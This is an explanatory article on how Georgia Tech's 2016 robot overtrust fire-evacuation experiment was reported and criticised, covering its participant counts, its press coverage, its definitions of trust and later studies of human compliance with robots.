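# How Paul Robinette's robot overtrust findings were received, and what they show about trust calibration

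## The 2016 fire-evacuation experiment

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the robot overtrust study at a conference on human-robot interaction in March 2016. They staged a fire in an office building and had a robot show people the way out. Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) that all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes before. Paul Robinette, the first author, had just finished a robotics doctorate on how guide robots' behaviour affects people's trust in them during evacuations. His advisers, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, were co-authors.

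### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance and trust are different, though everyday speech confuses them. A driver who follows her car's satellite navigation is relying on it, which is behaviour a passenger can observe. Trust is a belief. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) defines it as the belief that another agent will act to reduce a risk one has taken by depending on it. The driver trusts the device if she has a flight to catch and believes it will get her to the airport in time. She can also rely on it without trusting it, for instance because she is lost and has no better option.

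Trust calibration is the match between how far a driver trusts her navigation device and how reliable it is for the trip she is making. Overtrust means trusting it more than its reliability warrants because she underestimates the chance or consequences of a wrong turn. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to automated output and discount information that contradicts it, as when she drives past a "road closed" sign because the screen shows a clear road.

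Wagner and colleagues' definition of trust has another requirement that matters for the fire experiment. The person must also have a safe option, whose outcome does not depend on the other agent. The risky option must have a better outcome than the safe one if the other agent acts as hoped, and a worse outcome otherwise. Wagner's lecture slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, illustrate this with a game in which one person falls backwards and another catches them. Staying upright is worth 6 whatever the partner does, while leaning back is worth 12 with a catch and 0 without one. Under this definition, someone who does not know they can stay upright is not trusting anyone.

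### The earlier simulations

The team initially worried that people would trust guide robots too little. Evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, and crowding there can kill. Wagner cites the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died. A robot that pointed people to a different exit could help if they followed its directions.

The team first tested this in computer simulations. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to steer through a three-dimensional maze that resembled an office floor. Each person played two rounds, in different mazes, and decided before each round whether to use a guide robot. In some cases the robot went straight to the exit in under 30 seconds. In others it wandered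 and got there in about 90 seconds, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but participants had no way of knowing it would.

The experiment had two versions. In one, players could earn a $1 bonus that started to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, the instructions described an emergency and asked players to act as they would in a real one. A countdown ran in the middle of the screen, and players "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. For each version, the analysis of repeat use covered 90 people who had chosen to use the robot in the first round, 30 for each kind of robot behaviour.

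In the bonus version, where money was at stake, 42 of the 60 people whose robot had failed used it again, a drop of 30%. That was not much lower than the rate for the good robot, which 25 of its 30 users chose again. Yet reported trust in the failed robots fell by 53%. Many people who said they did not trust the robot still relied on it. Some explained that they were curious, some thought a poor guide was better than none, and some expected it to do better the second time. In the emergency version, 29 of 30 people stayed with the good robot, but only 31 of 60 stayed with a bad one, which Robinette and colleagues report as a 50% drop. Reported trust also matched the decision to follow more closely in the emergency version, with a second-round correlation of 0.745, compared with 0.422 in the bonus version, on a scale where 1 means that everyone who followed also reported trust and nobody else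 did.

Simulated danger seemed to make people choosier and to make following a robot a reasonable measure of trust. Both lessons shaped the design of the staged fire. The journal article appeared in 2017, but a 2015 technical report by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had already presented the results. The report also mentions pilot participants who quickly rejected a robot after one unexpected action.

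In pilot work, the team tried other kinds of failure, including a robot that searched the whole maze except the place where the exit was, and then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped this behaviour because the sessions ran too long and participants were slow to realise that anything was wrong.

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, a 2015 conference paper by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, described a later simulation that was much closer to the eventual experiment. A robot met each player at the entrance of a virtual office and led the way to a meeting room, directly or by a detour through and around another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and the player had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit. A marked exit was about as far away, and players could also go back the way they had come.

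In the emergency, 71% of the 56 people whose robot had taken a direct route followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken a detour. People had clearly noticed the detour, as only 21 of those 58 said the robot had guided them well, compared with 55 of the 56 in the direct group. An apology or a promise to do better made people willing to follow the robot again if it came during the emergency, but had no significant effect if it came straight after the detour. Of the 149 people across all versions of this simulation who did not follow the robot, 126 went to the nearby marked exit, which they could see on screen.

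Based on these results, the researchers expected most people to stop following a real robot if it got lost on the way to a meeting. Robinette told reporters that the team had feared people would not trust the robot enough to begin with, and that the team would have to do something to earn their trust.

### The staged fire

The team recruited participants at Georgia Tech, most of them students, paid them $10 each and did not mention an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told participants that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and take a comprehension test on it, and that the study was also testing how well the robot could guide people. This cover story gave participants a reason to notice and judge the robot's navigation.

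The robot was a modified Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research platform, with arms for pointing and a sign on its side, unlit at this stage, that read "Emergency Guide Robot". The team chose arms after design studies with 368 people, in which a robot's movement alone did not convey directions. A hidden researcher drove the robot throughout. This is called a Wizard-of-Oz study, and participants in one may believe the machine is acting on its own.

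Participants went one at a time. For half of those in the main study, the robot drove straight to the conference room. For the other half, according to Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Each participant then sat behind a closed door with a magazine article and a survey about robots while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

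When the participant opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, its sign now lit with red lights. The robot's white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building that the participant had never used. The doorway they had come in through was in the other direction, marked with exit signs. Given what the team knew about evacuees, participants should have favoured that doorway out of habit.

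### Who followed

All 26 people in the main study followed the robot. The team then ran small exploratory conditions to see what would stop people from following it. In some of these, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In the last, the robot directed people during the fire to a dark room with no visible exit and a doorway partly blocked by furniture.

| Condition | People | Followed the robot or stayed beside it | Left by the known exit |
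|---|---|---|---|
| Main study: direct walk to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Main study: circuitous walk | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Exploratory: broken robot | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Exploratory: immobilised robot | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Exploratory: directed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 4 | 2 |

These figures come from several consistent accounts. Wagner gives the two groups of 13, the five people with the immobilised robot and the six sent to the dark room. Georgia Tech puts the total at 42, which leaves five for the broken robot. Wagner and colleagues later wrote that 27 of 29 people followed or stood by a robot that had failed. Those 29 are the 13 from the circuitous walk plus the 16 in the exploratory conditions. The two exceptions match Gizmodo's report of two people who turned away from the dark room and left by the emergency exit. Of the other four sent to the dark room, two squeezed past a couch to enter it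 and two stood next to the robot until the researchers fetched them.

News reports also gave a larger number of participants for the main study. According to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), 30 people began it: 26 followed the robot, two never left the conference room, and the researchers removed two, which Ubergizmo says was for unrelated reasons. This is consistent with the "all 26" result, which covers only the people who left the room, met the robot in the smoke and stayed in the analysis. The total of 42 must exclude the same four people, since it is the sum of 26 and 16. Counting the two who stayed in the room would lower the share who followed the robot from 100% to 93% (26 of 28). But they are hardly evidence of distrust, because they seem never to have had to choose whether to follow the robot. They stayed behind a door during the alarm,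 as people in real buildings often do.

Each group had only 13 people, which limits what the perfect score can show. A true following rate of 80% after a bad walk would still be compatible with 13 out of 13, by the usual 95% standard. The result does rule out the figure from the office simulation, where only 24% of people were willing to follow a robot that had got lost. At that rate, the chance of all 13 following would be less than one in a hundred million. Something about the physical setting changed behaviour a great deal. Because everybody followed in both groups, the experiment gives no estimate of how much the bad walk mattered. It may have lowered people's confidence, but not enough to change where they went.

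In the main study the robot pointed to a real exit, and a participant might reasonably have supposed that an emergency robot knew something about where the fire was. Following it meant relying on a machine with a bad record, which is strange but not obviously a mistake. The dark room is the better test of error, and a smaller share of participants followed the robot there, with two of six going in. The abstract's statement that a majority "did not choose to safely exit the way they entered" is accurate, but half of that majority stood in the hallway beside the robot.

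### What participants said

According to Wagner and colleagues, most participants who had seen the robot fail said afterwards that they had noticed, so inattention to the first failure explains little of why people followed it. When asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues came to doubt that answer because they suspected that people had inferred their trust from what they had just done. Some participants mentioned that the robot's sign labelled it as an emergency guide and that this was an emergency.

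Other participants did not feel much at risk. Several attributed the danger to the experiment, and some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not think they were in immediate danger. Participants gave the scene low scores for realism, though Wagner notes a visible change in how confused they said they were. Gizmodo reported that all six people in the dark-room condition, including the two who had gone into the room, said they would not trust the robot again.

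According to Wagner's summary, few people noticed the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues write that many participants missed it and attended almost entirely to the robot. Neither account gives a number, though it matters for interpreting the result. Participants had entered through the doorway the sign marked, so they knew in some sense that it existed. But a person who steps into smoke and sees one brightly lit object pointing one way may never weigh the robot against another option. By the group's own definition, that person relied on the robot, but it is unclear whether they trusted it.

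## Press coverage and the authors' own interpretation, 2016 to 2018

Georgia Tech announced the study in a press release on 29 February 2016, nine days before the team presented it at the conference in New Zealand. Much of the news coverage drew on the release, in which Georgia Tech described 42 volunteers and quoted Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions". He was right about the 26 people in the main study, the number given in the abstract of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. But the release doesn't include that number, so a reader would conclude that all 42 had followed the robot.

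In a radio interview three weeks later, available as WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stood beside it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. In other accounts, two people left by the front, a discrepancy of one participant. Either way, about nine in ten participants followed the robot overall, and the main study was the only part in which everyone did.

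### The news reports

The World Economic Forum, in *Would you trust a robot to save your life?*, reused the release almost word for word. The Christian Science Monitor also gave the number of participants as 42 and wrote that they all followed the robot. CBS News, in *In emergencies, people place too much trust in robots*, reported that "all 24 participants" followed, a number that matches no group in the study. Engadget, summarising a New Scientist story, reported that 30 people started the experiment and 26 followed the robot. Selena Larson, who had interviewed Robinette for the Daily Dot, correctly reported 26 out of 26 in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots*.

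Discover's *Should Humans Trust Robots?* is one of the few reports with a caution about the small sample and the laboratory setting. In his blog post that April, *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier mostly quoted the release and added a few questions.

| Report | Participants | Dark-room result | Earlier simulations | Explanations or cautions |
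|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 42 | "Some" followed | Yes | Robot as authority figure |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 42 | "Some" followed | No | No real danger, youth, politeness, wish to complete the experiment |
| Gizmodo | No total | All six people | No | "Emergency" label |
| Engadget | 30 began, 26 followed | No | No | Sign, robot built for a specific task |
| Discover | 42 | "Some" followed | Yes, but without their emergencies | Small sample, laboratory setting |
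| CBS News | 24 | No | Yes, but without their emergencies | Robot as authority figure |
| Larson | 26 | Four of the six people | No | Sign, authority figure, mostly student sample |
| Schneier | 42 | No | Yes, in a quotation | Robot as authority figure |

The Monitor published the fullest list of the authors' alternative explanations. Participants might have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They were also young and perhaps more trusting of technology than most people. Only this last explanation has much to do with trusting the robot, since the other three would explain why somebody followed it without believing that it knew the way. Georgia Tech's release offered just one explanation, that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure, so that was the one that spread.

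The press reported the simulations less accurately. Georgia Tech had said that in simulation research "without a realistic emergency scenario", people did not trust a robot after it made mistakes. Discover and CBS News shortened this and wrongly said that the simulations had no emergency scenario. Both the maze and the virtual office had simulated emergencies, and in the maze the emergency made people quicker to abandon a robot that performed badly.

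The mistake matters because it makes the two sets of results look easy to reconcile, as if people were selective about trusting robots in calm conditions and deferred to them in a crisis. The team's own data did not fit that explanation. Something else about the real building must have made the difference, such as the physical robot, the smoke, or the presence of researchers down the hall. As recently as 2015, Robinette and colleagues had written that "even one mistake can cause a large loss in trust". Coverage in the Monitor, Gizmodo and Engadget left out the simulations, so readers could not tell that the fire result contradicted the team's earlier work.

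CBS News also called this the first study of how much people trust robots. Georgia Tech's claim was narrower and concerned trust in an emergency. Research on human-robot trust in general was already well under way. Wagner and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis that found 11 relevant articles.

Some of the earliest criticism came from readers commenting on Schneier's post. One argued that the sign on the robot said it was for emergencies, so its poor performance on the way to a meeting room was weak evidence of how it would do in a fire. Another replied that both jobs involve leading people from one place to another. A third noted that an experimenter had stepped in when the robot broke down, so participants might have assumed that somebody had since repaired it. Another complaint was that smoke filled the hallway participants had come in by, and everyone learns to avoid smoke. Engadget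 reported that the robot's route went through smoke too, so this may not have counted for much. The commenters were reacting quickly and had mostly read a summary, but their objections bear on the word "overtrust" because each gives participants a decent reason to follow the robot.

### Whether people trusted the robot more than humans

The Monitor's headline was "Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?", but the experiment had no human rescuers. Every participant met a robot and could either follow its directions or use a doorway with exit signs. The article contains no comparison with a human guide either.

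The exploratory conditions were the closest the study came to comparing a person's guidance with the robot's. A member of the study staff apologised to some participants, told them that the robot had broken down again and gave them directions to the conference room. They still followed the robot in the fire. This suggests that the human warning had little effect, but the staff member had given no advice on how to leave the building, so nobody had to choose between a human guide and a robot.

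Schneier wondered how the robot would compare with humans, such as someone in protective gear, a businesswoman or "an obviously panicky student". One of his readers proposed a control group that would test the claim in the Monitor's headline. In it, live humans would behave as the robot had, first getting lost and then giving directions in the emergency.

Some evidence even pointed the other way. Larson mentioned research in which people watched a human and an algorithm make predictions and then trusted the human more, even when the algorithm had been much more accurate. Seeing the algorithm make a mistake was enough to make them trust it less. This makes the headline a poor guess about people in general, although forecasting is too different from escaping a fire to show that a human guide would have done better in the smoke.

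### Whether people followed the robot to their deaths

Gizmodo opened its article by describing volunteers who followed a robot "into a blocked and abandoned room to die". Two people entered the room, out of six in that condition and 42 in the whole study, and the smoke was artificial. With only six people in the condition, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who would do the same runs from about 4% to 78%.

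The rest of the Gizmodo article is better than its opening. It reports in full how the six participants split and concedes that following the robot to the back exit was "not such a bad lapse in judgment", since the robot might have been programmed to choose the best way out. Wagner had also given reporters some encouragement by saying in the release that people followed the robot "even to the point where it might have put them in danger" in a real emergency. That description fits the dark room but overstates the main study, in which the robot pointed to a real exit.

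Gizmodo also reported that the researchers had concluded there is "no changing human nature". The Monitor quoted the authors' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". The second option makes sense only if people respond to a clear enough signal, and some did. According to the authors, the robot's errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that stopped people from following it.

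### Noel Sharkey's warning about military automation

The Monitor's article ended with comments from Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, who said, "People need to trust machines less." He called automation bias one of the biggest problems with military personnel, and wanted more research on how humans can keep "deliberative control", particularly of weapons.

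Sharkey was commenting on a US Air Force notice about a planned $7.5 million contract for research on trust between humans and machines, although his quotation reads like a reaction to the experiment because it follows an account of the fire. The Monitor took it from Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots*, a reprint of an article that the news site Vocativ first published on 24 August 2015, six months before Georgia Tech's release. Sharkey objected to the notice's references to "shared awareness" and "shared intent", which he thought machines did not have. An Air Force spokesman told Vocativ that its researchers studied trust calibration and wanted "appropriate" trust, not simply more of it.

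The Monitor linked the two stories because the Air Force Office of Scientific Research had partly funded the fire study. Their subject matter also overlaps. Vocativ's main example was a Patriot missile battery that shot down a British jet in the 2003 Iraq war, killing both crew, and then an American jet a week and a half later. Its operators had deferred to its analysis. Heather Roff, who studies ethics and military technology, described a screen showing that the system would fire unless the operators acted, and they did not act. Their error was failing to intervene, whereas the evacuees had no machine to override and had to go somewhere whatever they thought of the robot. The evacuees' behaviour is therefore a loose analogy for what worried Sharkey.

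### The 2018 column

By 2018, members of the team were presenting the result in two different ways. The more confident version appears in a magazine column on computing ethics that Wagner and Howard wrote with Jason Borenstein, who directs research ethics programmes at Georgia Tech. They argue that people overtrust a robot when they underestimate the loss if it fails, the chance that it will fail, or both. They write that trusting "intelligent" technology is in a sense a more extreme version of automation bias. Early research on that bias dealt mainly with autopilots and factories, and the three writers expect people to defer more as robots become more sophisticated.

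The fire experiment cannot show that the effect is more extreme with robots than with simpler machines, because it did not test any simpler machines. One of Schneier's readers had bet that a flashing "this way" sign would have worked just as well.

The column's headline figure is that 95% of participants (40 of 42) followed the robot or stood by it. This figure combines the main study with the exploratory conditions, and it includes two people who stood in the hallway instead of going to the dark room as the robot directed. They may have been waiting for better directions or for a person to turn up, and standing near a robot is weak evidence of trusting it. The share who followed the robot is still high, at 88% on Robinette's radio figures and 90% on the other accounts. The columnists also describe the robot as programmed to give its directions, and leave out the hidden researcher who controlled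 it.

The columnists then turn from the fire to cars. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive while its "autopilot" is steering, yet videos show people sitting in the back seat at highway speed. The columnists worry that drivers will eat, watch films or send children on trips alone, and that when a sensor fails the car may hit an obstacle at full speed with nobody ready to intervene. They suggest that if people defer to a driving system as they did to the guide robot, they may underestimate the chance of a crash. This is a fair hypothesis, but a driver may have used the same system for months without trouble, while the evacuees had known their robot for a few minutes and half of those in the main study had already seen it get lost. A driver's misplaced confidence could come from long good experience, which the fire experiment did not study.

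The column also discusses healthcare robots for children. Wagner and colleagues describe a related survey of parents about robotic exoskeletons for children with mobility impairments. The children's average age was under nine. Most parents expected their children to run, jump or climb in the device, and 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle risky situations. These answers are worrying, although the 62% measures parents' trust in their child and is only weak evidence of their trust in the exoskeleton.

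The first recommended remedy is for designers to avoid, at least in some cases, features that encourage people to think of a robot as human. Robots may also need to monitor whether a user is paying attention and recognise whether the user is a child or has an impairment. Users should have the chance to learn how a robot can fail. A car should warn its driver before a situation it may handle badly, such as a left turn, and suggest switching the autopilot off.

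The fire study supports some of this advice better than the rest. The robot hardly looked human, and participants who explained their choice mentioned its sign, so the study gives little reason to blame human likeness. Teaching people that a robot can fail does not look sufficient, since half of the main group had watched it fail and others had heard a researcher say it was broken. A warning at the moment of decision has better support, because errors during the fire did change some people's behaviour. Robinette told WUSF that he wanted a robot to tell people when it had made a mistake and whether to trust it in future. Discover pointed out that this is hard if the robot has not detected its mistake.

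### The 2018 framework paper

The second text is the framework paper by Wagner, Robinette and Howard, the source of the group's definition of trust. It came out in November 2018, two months after the column, and its account of what the fire experiment showed is much less certain. The difference probably does not reflect a change of mind, because the journal had received the first version in December 2016.

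Wagner and colleagues treat the decision to trust as a judgement about risk. They calculate the risk by multiplying the loss from each possible robot action by the probability of that action, then adding the results. If only one kind of failure matters, the risk is the loss from that failure times its probability. The person compares their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong, with the amount of risk they are willing to bear.

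Suppose someone in a smoky hallway will accept a risk of up to 10 points. Being led into a dead end counts as 100 points of harm, and the robot has a 30% chance of leading her into one. The true risk of following the robot is 30 points, so she should ignore it.

| Her judgement | Loss if the robot fails | Chance of failure | Risk | Follows the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | 30% | 30 | No |
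| Underestimates the chance | 100 | 5% | 5 | Yes |
| Underestimates the loss | 20 | 30% | 6 | Yes |
| Underestimates both | 20 | 5% | 1 | Yes |

Any of the three mistakes is enough to make her follow, and each is overtrust in the column's sense. A participant who thought an emergency robot was bound to know the way out would belong in the second row. Those who said they did not feel in immediate danger were right, although they resemble the third row. The fire was fake, and the real loss from following a bad robot was perhaps a minute of confusion. Replacing 100 with 1 lowers the true risk to 0.3, which makes following sensible and means no overtrust is involved.

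The other term is also hard to apply. Nobody can say that participants underestimated the robot's chance of failing without knowing what that chance was. This robot had no failure rate of its own, because a researcher was steering it and, in the main study, the researchers had decided that it would point to a real exit.

Wagner and colleagues had used the framework to predict that people who saw a robot make mistakes on the way to the conference room would think it more likely to fail, and would then refuse to follow it. That prediction failed, and the authors suggest several possible reasons. Participants may not have treated the first walk as a guide to how the robot would behave in a fire, or may not have felt at risk. The explanation the authors find most interesting is that people in emergencies become passive, accept instructions and fix on the most obvious way out, which here was wherever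 the robot was pointing.

If that is what happened, participants may not have realised they had a choice. The authors conclude that the situation "may not meet the conditions for trust", because their definition requires a safe alternative and they hold that the person must recognise it. Later in the paper they write that whether trust was involved at all is "open to debate". If the participants fall outside the framework's scope, its failed prediction does not count against it, but this concession also undermines the claim of overtrust, since participants who were not trusting the robot cannot have trusted it too much.

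The framework paper's explanation, that people fixed on the robot and did not weigh their options, also conflicts with the column's account of what participants were thinking. In the column, most participants said they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could program it to lead people astray. Those beliefs about the robot sound like trust. Both explanations could be true of different participants, or of the same ones if they acted first and found their reasons when surveyed.

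Participants who say they trusted the robot may not mean what the researchers mean by "trust", so their answers cannot settle whether they did. In an earlier online study, Wagner and Robinette asked 128 people to read short stories and say whether a character's choice showed trust. For stories that met the framework's conditions for trust, 93% of responses agreed with the framework. In other stories, the character had no control over the outcome and so no choice to make. The researchers judged that these stories did not require trust, but the framework paper reports that 34% of people disagreed.

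Wagner and colleagues do not repeat these doubts in their conclusions. They write that "at least in some situations, people trust autonomous robots too much", and cite the staged-fire study as support.

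## Tests and criticism by other researchers since 2017

### What 26 people can show

All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, but the true following rate could be below 100%. The 95% interval runs from 87% to 100%, because at a true rate of 87%, all 26 would follow the robot only about once in 40 repeats of the study. For the 13 people who had watched the robot get lost, the interval runs from 75% to 100%.

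These figures support the claim that most people like the participants would follow this robot in this building, but they are weak evidence on whether its mistakes mattered. Suppose that everyone follows a competent robot and that a bad walk puts off one person in ten. There would still be about a one-in-four chance that all 13 people in the bad-walk group followed the robot. This is a ceiling effect, in which a test cannot separate the groups because nearly everybody gets the top score.

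The intervals also assume that the participants were a random sample of the people the result is supposed to describe, but most were students at one technical university. In *Piggybacking Robots*, a study at two Harvard dormitories, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) found that people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help a robot (correlation 0.38). If Georgia Tech students trust machines more than most people do, the rate among the general public could be below 87%. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that researchers who stage emergencies on campus also need to finish within a few days, because word can spread quickly at a university.

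### Trust in the researchers

Participants in the fire study had volunteered for a university experiment in a university building. They might have followed the robot because they assumed the researchers would not let it lead them anywhere dangerous, rather than because they trusted the robot itself. A defender of the overtrust reading can answer that trusting a machine usually involves trusting the people behind it. Few airline passengers know how an autopilot works, and they count on the airline to have checked it. But a robot in a shopping centre has no researchers nearby, so it matters how people treat a robot that nobody has vouched for.

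Booth and colleagues came close to testing this. In March 2016 they placed a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, by the locked doors of the two dormitories. The people who met it had not signed up for a study. A hidden operator had the robot ask them, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting strangers in behind them, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

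Three of 16 people who were alone let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The researchers then disguised it as a courier for an invented company, Robot Grub, with a box of cookies on top. This time, 16 of 21 people who were alone and 8 of 10 groups let it in.

The 2018 ethics column left out the 3-of-16 result, which most clearly shows people turning a robot down. It reported only the rates for groups and for individuals who met the food courier, and in both conditions the robot usually succeeded.

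Even so, it may not reflect caution about security. When the plain robot was inside and asked to be let out, only 4 of 10 individuals helped, and the difference between 4 of 10 and 3 of 16 could easily be chance. Many people said they did not know what the robot was for. They may have had no reason to help it, and the cookies supplied one. The "Emergency Guide Robot" sign may also have given people a reason to follow the robot in the fire.

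In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they still helped it through the door. The column described these as 15 participants, although seven were groups. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as believing that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. People who seriously thought the robot might be a bomb did not believe this, so they do not fit the definition, even if they relied on its good behaviour or took a chance on it. Neither does the student who said she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat.

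The dormitory study had no human visitor for comparison, but Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The plain robot's success rate with individuals was low by comparison, though airports and dormitories differ in many ways.

### Going along with the experiment

Robinette and his colleagues' possible explanations for why people followed the robot included politeness and a belief that following was part of the task. Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for cues in an experiment that lead participants to do what they think the researchers want. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues argue in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that volunteering for a study is a small act of compliance, which makes people readier to agree to larger requests.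 They cite a 1966 experiment in which housewives who had answered a telephone survey were twice as likely to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. They also describe a study in which 27 of 40 people poured orange juice on a plant at a home robot's request. Compliance was about the same whether or not the robot had malfunctioned.

The best reply is that volunteers do not follow a robot's every prompt, and Washburn and colleagues' own experiment offers some support for this. In spring 2022, they asked undergraduates in a library at the University of Nevada, Reno, to follow a delivery robot, driven by a hidden operator, and drop off packages. On one route, the robot stopped at a door marked "Emergency Exit Only. Alarm Will Sound." Nobody opened the door in any of the 14 trials, even when the robot waited there for a minute.

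However, the robot could only make simple sounds on this route, and people were unsure what it was requesting. One remarked that an Amazon driver would not open someone's door. The result would have been better evidence of resistance if the request had been clear. When the robot nudged the door instead, all three people who saw it thought the robot was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it. As in the fire study, an obvious error at the moment of decision had more effect than an earlier one.

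Some participants may have taken the fire alarm for a drill or guessed that it was part of the study. Wagner accepts that if an emergency is not convincing, "the validity of the data is uncertain". But people often doubt real alarms too. He notes that a typical response is to assume a false alarm and do nothing, so sceptical participants may still show how people behave when an alarm sounds. Their behaviour does not support the claim of overtrust, however, because they were right that there was no danger.

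### Mistakes, crowds and the other exit

One of Schneier's readers suggested that even a participant who took the fire seriously might have discounted the earlier walk. But people in simulations seemed to use a robot's earlier navigation to predict how it would do in an emergency.

In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner had 480 online participants follow a robot to a virtual meeting room. For half of them, the robot made a figure-eight detour around an office on the way. An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to get out. The robot either led them towards an exit or stood still and pointed to the next robot in a chain. In half the conditions, a crowd of simulated people ran the other way, towards an exit that was equally far away. Each condition had about 60 participants.

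| Robot's behaviour | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Led the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Led the way after a mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

The detour reduced the rate of following the robot most, from 45% to 12%, when the robot led the way and there was a crowd to follow instead. With no crowd, the drop from 75% to 60% could be chance. A robot's record may matter more when people have an obvious alternative, and participants in the staged fire had no crowd to join because they went through it one at a time. In pilot studies, 64% of people rated the robot a bad guide after the detour, so not everyone saw it as a failure.

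When the robot pointed one way and the crowd ran the other, 87% of people went with the crowd if the robot had made no mistake and 90% if it had. Nayyar (2020) summed up the finding as a tendency to follow crowds instead of a robot's directions. The finding limits how far the fire result applies, since most public buildings have other people in them. The size of the effect is less certain, because simulations may understate how many people would follow a physical robot past a crowd. The 2016 robot also stood and pointed, and 13 out of 13 people followed it in the real hallway. Its nearest equivalent in the simulation, a pointing robot that had made a mistake with no crowd around, attracted only 19% of people. Wagner reports "mixed results" from his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulation findings in physical experiments.

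The hardest objection to answer is that the robot in the main study pointed to a usable exit, so following it was not plainly a mistake. If a decision is judged on what the person knew at the time, following the robot can still be called overtrust, because participants gave up a familiar, signposted exit for an unknown one on the advice of a guide that had got lost in half the cases. But this defence applies only to participants who had both exits in mind. Washburn and colleagues report a figure missing from Wagner's accounts: only a third of participants noticed the doorway they had entered by. If that share holds for the 26, about nine people knew of both exits, and all of them followed the robot, which gives a lower confidence limit of about 66% for the rate of following. These nine are better evidence of overtrust than the full 26, although some of them would have been guided by a robot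 that had made no earlier mistakes.

Washburn and colleagues also studied attention in the library experiment. On another route, the robot stopped beside an emergency exit while participants searched for the office where they should leave a package. Participants later reported noticing the exit in 6 of 14 trials when the robot only made sounds, and in none of six when it also spoke. Washburn and colleagues conclude that an evacuation robot would probably keep people from noticing their surroundings. This is a plausible explanation of what happened in the fire, but a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The questionnaire may also be a poor measure of what people saw, because one group put its package against the emergency exit but did not report noticing it.

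*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to address several of these problems, but gives no results. Participants wear a headset and tour virtual university buildings with a robot, which tells them they may leave by any exit and has them choose one. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a fire or a shooting begins, and the robot leads them away from clearly marked exits. Following it would much more clearly be a mistake, and eye tracking could show whether people had looked at the exit signs. Participants would still know they were in an experiment.

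### Responsibility and the meaning of overtrust

People might also follow a robot they do not think reliable because it spares them a decision. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that evacuees may have shifted responsibility to the robot, which let them put some of the blame on it if things went badly. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest that residents in the bomb cases assumed somebody else would deal with the danger. Neither team tested the idea. If it is right, people who expect to be held responsible for the outcome should be less willing to follow.

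In their own experiment, Ullrich and colleagues studied how trust builds up. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10 before the failures, while checks fell from 3.2 a week to 2.3. By the end, 58% of the imaginary cats had died.

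Half of the participants had watched a video of the robot failing before the safari. Their trust started at 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who had seen it succeed, but after a week of reliable feeding the gap was less than one point. People can evidently discount a failure they have seen. However, these participants had good reason to do so after a week of reliable feeding, so the cat study is a better model of a driver who has grown used to an assisted driving system than of a person in the staged fire.

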